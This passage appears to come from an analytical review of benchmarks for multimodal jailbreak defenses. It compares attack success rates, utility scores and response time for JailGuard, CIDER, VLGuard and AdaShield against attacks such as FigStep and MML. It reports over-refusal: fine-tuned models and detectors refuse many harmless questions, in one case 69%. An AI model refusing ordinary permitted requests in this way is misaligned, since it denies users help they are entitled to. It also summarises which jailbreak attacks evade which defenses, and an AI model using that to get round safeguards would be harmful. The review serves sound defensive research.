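Weng and colleagues suggest that JailGuard did badly because it relies on the model's own safety training. If a model complies with every altered copy of a harmful request, the answers agree and JailGuard does not flag the request. The preprint gives the share of attack inputs that JailGuard flagged, which can be used to check this explanation. The next table averages the results over all eight attacks and adds the blank-image control, all under the HarmBench classifier.

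| Model | Inputs flagged | ASR without JailGuard | ASR with JailGuard | ASR with a blank image, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 36% | 0.497 | 0.404 | 0.590 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7b | 63% | 0.312 | 0.226 | 0.315 |
| Qwen-VL | 79% | 0.167 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| InstructBLIP | 49% | 0.303 | 0.093 | 0.105 |
| MiniGPT4-7b | 66% | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.605 |
| MiniGPT4-13b | 51% | 0.433 | 0.268 | 0.735 |

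The results on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-v1.5 support this explanation. JailGuard flagged the most inputs on Qwen-VL, which had the lowest ASR without a defense, and the fewest on LLaVA-v1.5, which had the highest. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of JailGuard, with detection rates of 39.5% on LLaVA-v1.5, 77.5% on Qwen-VL and 94% on GPT-4V.

But a high detection rate is useful only if the flagged inputs would otherwise have produced harmful answers. With ADV-64 on LLaVA-v1.5, JailGuard flagged 80 of the 200 inputs, yet the number of harmful answers fell only from 102 to 96. If it had caught successful and failed attacks equally often, about 61 harmful answers would have remained:

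$$102 \times \left(1 - \frac{80}{200}\right) \approx 61$$

JailGuard therefore mostly flagged attacks that would have failed anyway. With FigStep on Qwen-VL, by contrast, it flagged 159 inputs, and harmful answers fell from 84 to 18, close to the 17 that the same calculation predicts.

The blank-image control results may explain the difference. LLaVA-v1.5 gave harmful answers to 59% of requests paired with only a blank image. If the attack image isn't what makes the model comply, rotating it won't change the answer. On InstructBLIP, where the optimized images succeeded more often than the blank image, JailGuard cut ImgJP's success rate from 0.43 to 0.065. MiniGPT4-7b fits this explanation less well, since JailGuard more than halved its ASR even though the model usually complied with a blank image.

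### What CIDER's low rates leave out

The controls raise a different problem for CIDER, which looks for signs of an optimized image and doesn't check whether the request is harmful. Its threshold lets most ordinary images through, even with harmful requests. Without a defense, harmful requests with a blank image succeeded about as often as most optimization-based attacks. CIDER would probably let most of these inputs through, although Weng and colleagues didn't test the controls with defenses. A low ASR with CIDER therefore shows that it detects optimized images, but is little evidence of whether the protected model would refuse the same requests with an ordinary picture.

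Two of CIDER's results are also hard to reconcile. With ADV-64, about 29 of 160 inputs passed CIDER and got harmful answers from LLaVA-v1.6. LLaVA-v1.5 gave no harmful answers, although it complied more often than LLaVA-v1.6 when neither model had a defense. This difference is surprising because CIDER's decision doesn't depend on the model it protects, and Weng and colleagues prepared the VisualAdv images for both models on the same surrogate. The setup may have differed between the two models in some way that the paper doesn't report.

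Little independent evidence exists on how CIDER handles other kinds of attack. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it on attacks that encode a request in an image, and it blocked at most 9% of inputs. Every harmful request that had succeeded before still succeeded with at least one attack. This evidence is weak because the scores come from an early implementation of CIDER with errors that the researchers later corrected.

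Weng and colleagues also didn't adapt any attack to the defense it faced. Their figures probably overstate how well the defenses work, because an attacker who knows about a defense can look for inputs it misses. Zong and colleagues did try white-box attacks on models fine-tuned with VLGuard. The attacks made the models more harmful, though still safer than the originals.

### A larger comparison gives a different order

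*OmniSafeBench-MM*, the larger benchmark from December 2025, includes versions of all four defenses. It replaces the single judgment of harmful or harmless with three scores:

- **Harm**, from 1 to 10, rates how serious the consequences would be if someone acted on the answer.
- **Fit to the request**, from 1 to 5, rates how fully the answer does what the user asked.
- **Detail**, from 1 to 5, rates how usable the answer is without outside knowledge.

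An attack succeeds only if all three scores are at least 3, so a harmful answer that is too vague to act on counts as a failure. This rule can lower success rates considerably. On the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, ImgJP succeeded 15.4% of the time in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, compared with 60% in MMJ-Bench under the HarmBench classifier. The two benchmarks also used different requests, but *OmniSafeBench-MM* attributes its low rates on this model mainly to answers that lacked detail.

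MMJ-Bench tested three of the four defenses on OpenAI's GPT-4o, against FigStep and newer attacks, including CS-DJ and MML. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each.

| Defense on GPT-4o | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.67% | 23.00% | 56.60% |
| AdaShield-S | 1.27% | 9.07% | 37.93% |
| JailGuard | 9.13% | 3.13% | 56.13% |
| CIDER | 9.20% | 3.20% | 55.47% |

The best defense depends on the attack. AdaShield-S was by far the best of the three against FigStep, which is consistent with MMJ-Bench, but JailGuard and CIDER did better than AdaShield-S against CS-DJ. None of the three protected well against MML, and JailGuard and CIDER had almost no effect on it. *OmniSafeBench-MM* shares four authors with *JailGuard*, but its results don't consistently favor that defense.

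These results also complicate two conclusions from MMJ-Bench. Weak safety training can't easily explain why JailGuard failed against FigStep here, because GPT-4o resisted more than 90% of FigStep attempts without any defense. And CIDER was made for optimization-based attacks but worked well against CS-DJ, which isn't one, so the type of attack a defense was made for doesn't reliably predict where it will work.

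Defenses outside MMJ-Bench did much better against MML. MLLM-Protector, which checks the model's answer instead of the input, reduced MML's ASR to 0.27%. None of the four defenses in MMJ-Bench checks the answer for harm. ShieldLM also checks answers, but MML still had an ASR of 56.27% against it.

VLGuard requires access to the model's internals, so *OmniSafeBench-MM* tested it on LLaVA-1.5 instead of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning reduced FigStep's ASR from 15.47% to zero, which agrees with MMJ-Bench. It also reduced the ASR of another newer attack, HIMRD, from 20.20% to 1.20%. CS-DJ had no successes with or without VLGuard.

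MML's success rate rose slightly after VLGuard fine-tuning, from 0.67% to 1.13% in the results table but from 0.93% to 1.73% in the text. MMJ-Bench suggests that fine-tuning may have created a new weakness. The rates in the table fit a test of 1,500 cases, which would mean a rise from 10 successes to 17. That change is too small to establish a new weakness, and MML was a poor test of VLGuard because it almost never worked on the original model.

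## What the defenses cost in ordinary use

A defense that refused every request would bring the attack success rate (ASR) to zero but make the model useless. Weng and colleagues therefore also measured utility, how well a model does ordinary tasks, with and without each defense. The two detectors, JailGuard and CIDER, lowered utility on all six models. VLGuard and AdaShield-A had little effect on most models and improved some, but AdaShield-A halved LLaVA-v1.5's utility score.

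### How MM-Vet measures utility

The utility score comes from *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 218 questions about 200 images. The questions test six abilities: recognition, knowledge, reading text in images, spatial awareness, language generation and math. Most questions need several at once. One asks what a girl at a blackboard will write, so the model has to find her in the picture, read the sum and solve it.

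GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it a grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Yu and colleagues checked these grades on 138 questions that people could mark objectively. GPT-4's grades differed from the human grades by 0.042 on average, compared with 0.273 for simple keyword matching. GPT-4's grades vary slightly from run to run, so Yu and colleagues averaged five runs. Weng and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the grading.

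The table gives the average grade for each model. A dash means that they didn't test the combination.

| Model | No defense | VLGuard | AdaShield-A | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 0.306 | 0.307 | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.285 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7b | 0.305 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.262 | 0.298 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.495 | 0.292 | 0.246 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.261 | – | 0.299 | 0.127 | 0.179 |
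| MiniGPT4-7b | 0.227 | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| MiniGPT4-13b | 0.197 | – | 0.247 | 0.161 | 0.049 |

A difference of 0.01 equals about two fully correct answers out of 218, so the smallest changes in the table mean little. All six models were also weak before any defense was applied, compared with GPT-4V, which scored 0.677 in Yu and colleagues' tests.

### False alarms from the detectors

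When a detector wrongly flags an ordinary image, the model refuses to answer and scores zero on that question. Weng and colleagues conclude that JailGuard and CIDER may misclassify many ordinary inputs as jailbreaks, but they don't report how many. The scores allow an estimate. If refusals fall evenly across easy and hard questions, the share of questions refused is

$$r = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{defended}}}{S_{\text{base}}}$$

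where each $S$ is an MM-Vet score. For JailGuard on Qwen-VL this gives 1 − 0.246/0.492, or half of all questions. The next table gives the estimate for both detectors, along with the share of attacks that JailGuard flagged.

| Model | Harmless questions refused, JailGuard (estimate) | Attacks flagged, JailGuard | Harmless questions refused, CIDER (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 7% | 36% | 38% |
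| LLaVA-v1.6-7b | 2% | 63% | 14% |
| Qwen-VL | 50% | 79% | 41% |
| InstructBLIP | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| MiniGPT4-7b | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| MiniGPT4-13b | 75% | 51% | 18% |

JailGuard flagged most attacks and almost no ordinary questions on LLaVA-v1.6, but on the two MiniGPT4 models it seems to have flagged ordinary questions more often than attacks. This helps explain why it reduced ASR on MiniGPT4-7b, a model that usually complied with harmful requests even when the image was blank. JailGuard lowered that model's average ASR from 0.289 to 0.119, while refusing 66% of inputs at random would have lowered it to about 0.10.

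One possible cause is the rotation that JailGuard applies to images. Many MM-Vet questions require reading text, and a model may answer differently when the text is sideways or upside down. A weak model's answers may also vary without good reason. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning JailGuard's settings to each model before use, but Weng and colleagues don't report doing so.

CIDER can be used to test the assumption that refusals are spread evenly across questions. Its decisions don't depend on the model it protects, so it should flag the same MM-Vet questions for every model. Yet the estimated share of questions flagged ranges from 14% to 51%. Part of this variation could be because models earn their points on different questions. Xu and colleagues found that CIDER mostly hurt recognition, knowledge and language generation, and had little effect on reading text, spatial awareness and math.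 A model that earned more of its score from reading text would therefore lose less.

The spread may also come from a more lenient CIDER threshold for the two models that MMJ-Bench added, LLaVA-v1.6 and MiniGPT4-13b, although the paper doesn't mention one. Their estimates are the lowest, at 14% and 18%, and they had the highest ASR with CIDER against both ADV-16 and ADV-64. The estimates for the other four models range from 38% to 51%. Xu and colleagues had already tested those four, and the MM-Vet scores they reported with CIDER are identical to those in MMJ-Bench.

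MiniGPT4-13b's score without a defense may also be too low. Yu and colleagues scored what appears to be the same model at 0.244, while MMJ-Bench reports 0.197. Using the higher score would raise the estimate for CIDER from 18% to 34%.

CIDER's false-alarm rate must have been at least 20%, or 44 of 218 questions, however the refusals were spread. Qwen-VL's average score fell by 0.200, and each refusal lowers the score on a question by at most one point. This assumes that the other answers and their grades stayed the same. Xu and colleagues had aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

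But they set the threshold using five ordinary images paired with unrelated harmful requests. In MM-Vet, each question is about its image, so the text and image start out closer in meaning. Removing noise from the image also removes detail, which could reduce that similarity enough to trigger the detector.

Xu and colleagues tried giving the model the cleaned image instead of refusing. This hardly affected utility, but it made the defense much weaker. They suggested using several thresholds for different types of content, but left this to future work.

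### VLGuard and AdaShield-A

Weng and colleagues say that VLGuard and AdaShield-A have "minimal to positive impact" on utility. That is fair for VLGuard, which slightly raised the scores of three models and lowered MiniGPT4-7b's by 11%. The gains on LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-VL amount to fewer than three correct answers each.

AdaShield-A had much larger effects, both good and bad. It raised LLaVA-v1.6's score by 22% and cut LLaVA-v1.5's by half, a loss of about 34 correct answers. The average score over the six models fell only from 0.298 to 0.295 because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Weng and colleagues don't discuss the loss on LLaVA-v1.5.

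MMJ-Bench doesn't explain the gains either. Checking the image for unsafe intent, as the prompt requires, might also help with ordinary questions. LLaVA-v1.5 may instead have followed the prompt's instructions about refusing. The paper gives no example answers, so readers can't tell whether it refused or just answered badly. The large changes also suggest that AdaShield-A often failed to skip its prompt on harmless inputs.

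### The trade-off between safety and utility

Weng and colleagues plotted each model's MM-Vet score against its average ASR, both without a defense and with each one. A good defense lowers the ASR and keeps the score high. VLGuard came closest to this on LLaVA-v1.6, where average ASR fell from 0.312 to zero and the MM-Vet score rose from 0.305 to 0.333. On Qwen-VL it also kept the score high, but average ASR fell only from 0.167 to 0.127.

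Weng and colleagues conclude that it is hard to find one defense that balances safety and utility for every model. The scores support this. VLGuard did little to protect Qwen-VL, AdaShield-A substantially reduced LLaVA-v1.5's utility, and each detector lowered the utility scores of at least three models by more than 30%.

The plot is less useful for ranking the defenses, because AdaShield-A and CIDER each faced only one type of attack.

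### Harmless requests that look risky

MM-Vet can't measure over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about a photograph of a weapon in a museum, because it resembles a harmful one. MM-Vet's questions are plainly harmless, so a model could answer all of them normally and still over-refuse.

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether two of the same defenses, VLGuard and the fixed-prompt version of AdaShield, make models refuse harmless requests. In one test, they asked models to describe images that VLGuard's creators had labeled safe. In another, they used MM-SafetyBench questions with the harmful content removed, and gave the models either no image or a blank one. Both defenses made models refuse many of these requests. Some of the MM-SafetyBench questions made no sense without their original pictures, so Guo and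 colleagues focused on how much each defense increased refusals.

They also showed that refusal counts can be misleading. They instructed three models to apologize after answering each question. On FigStep, this brought the measured ASR close to zero. On MM-Vet, it raised the measured refusal rate from zero to nearly 100%, but one model, InternVL2, lost only a little accuracy because it was still answering the questions. MM-Vet's graded answers are therefore a better measure of usefulness than refusal counts.

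Guo and colleagues' remedy is to have a separate language model check the text of a request before the VLM sees it. The checker can also read a caption of the image. The results depended heavily on the type of request:

- On VLSafe, a set of harmful questions about ordinary photographs, the smaller Llama 3.1 model let through only 0.7% of requests.
- On FigStep, the larger Llama 3.1 model let through 35.2%, or 2.8% when its instructions named the kind of harm to look for.
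- On VLGuard's harmful requests about safe images, the larger model still let through 22.2% with both captions and those instructions.

Guo and colleagues looked at some of the VLGuard requests that got through and judged that they posed little real risk. On two LLaVA-1.5 models, the checker balanced safety and helpfulness better than fine-tuning on VLGuard did. Guo and colleagues argue that the safety training of existing language models already provides much of the protection, and they don't present the checker as a better defense.

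### Why VLGuard can cause over-refusal

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) traced VLGuard's over-refusal to its training data. Some opening words appear mainly in harmful requests, which VLGuard pairs with refusals, and others appear mainly in harmless ones. A model can therefore learn to refuse based on a request's opening word instead of its meaning.

Chen and colleagues tested this by rewording harmless questions to start with a word associated with refusal. They also measured refusals on unaltered harmless questions from a second safety dataset, SPA-VL. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. VQAv2 tests models on ordinary questions about images.

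| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | VLGuard questions refused | VLGuard questions refused after rewording | SPA-VL questions refused | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36% | 0.36% | 14.72% | 78.53% |
| Fine-tuned on VLGuard | 4.48% | 91.76% | 68.68% | 78.23% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.25% | 7.56% | 18.11% | 77.04% |

The SPA-VL result matters most for MMJ-Bench because it involved no rewording. Fine-tuning on VLGuard raised refusals of harmless questions from about 15% to 69%, while accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model in a similar way, mixing VLGuard with ordinary examples, and its MM-Vet score stayed at 0.31. Their version may have refused just as many risky-looking questions without its score changing.

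The same reliance on surface words also makes the fine-tuned model easier to attack. An attack that exploited this reliance raised the ASR on VLGuard's harmful requests from 0.23% to 54.98%.

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose harmful knowledge instead of teaching it to refuse. The better of their two methods, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material. It kept refusals of harmless questions low, and the same attack had an ASR of only 10.18%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point, averaged over four tests of ordinary questions.

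But the refusal rate may make RMU look better than it is. The RMU model refused only 4.75% of VLGuard's harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 93.96%. If it also gave irrelevant answers to harmless questions that look risky, the refusal rate would not count them. Grading the usefulness of those answers, as MM-Vet does for ordinary questions, would show whether this happens.

### Added response time

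In their introduction, Weng and colleagues list added response time among the things they evaluate. Neither the conference version nor the preprint gives figures for it, and the preprint has no appendix.

Xu and colleagues timed the two detectors and found that CIDER added about one second per input. With JailGuard, responses took more than eight times as long as with the model alone, because the model has to answer several altered copies of each input. The time rose from 6.4 seconds to 53.2 on LLaVA-v1.5, and from 37 seconds to more than five minutes on MiniGPT4. Using four copies instead of eight should remove about half of the extra time, and Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced JailGuard's accuracy only slightly.

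VLGuard should add almost no time per request, since the extra work happens during training. AdaShield-A selects a prompt for each input, which the model then has to process, but neither paper reports how long this takes.
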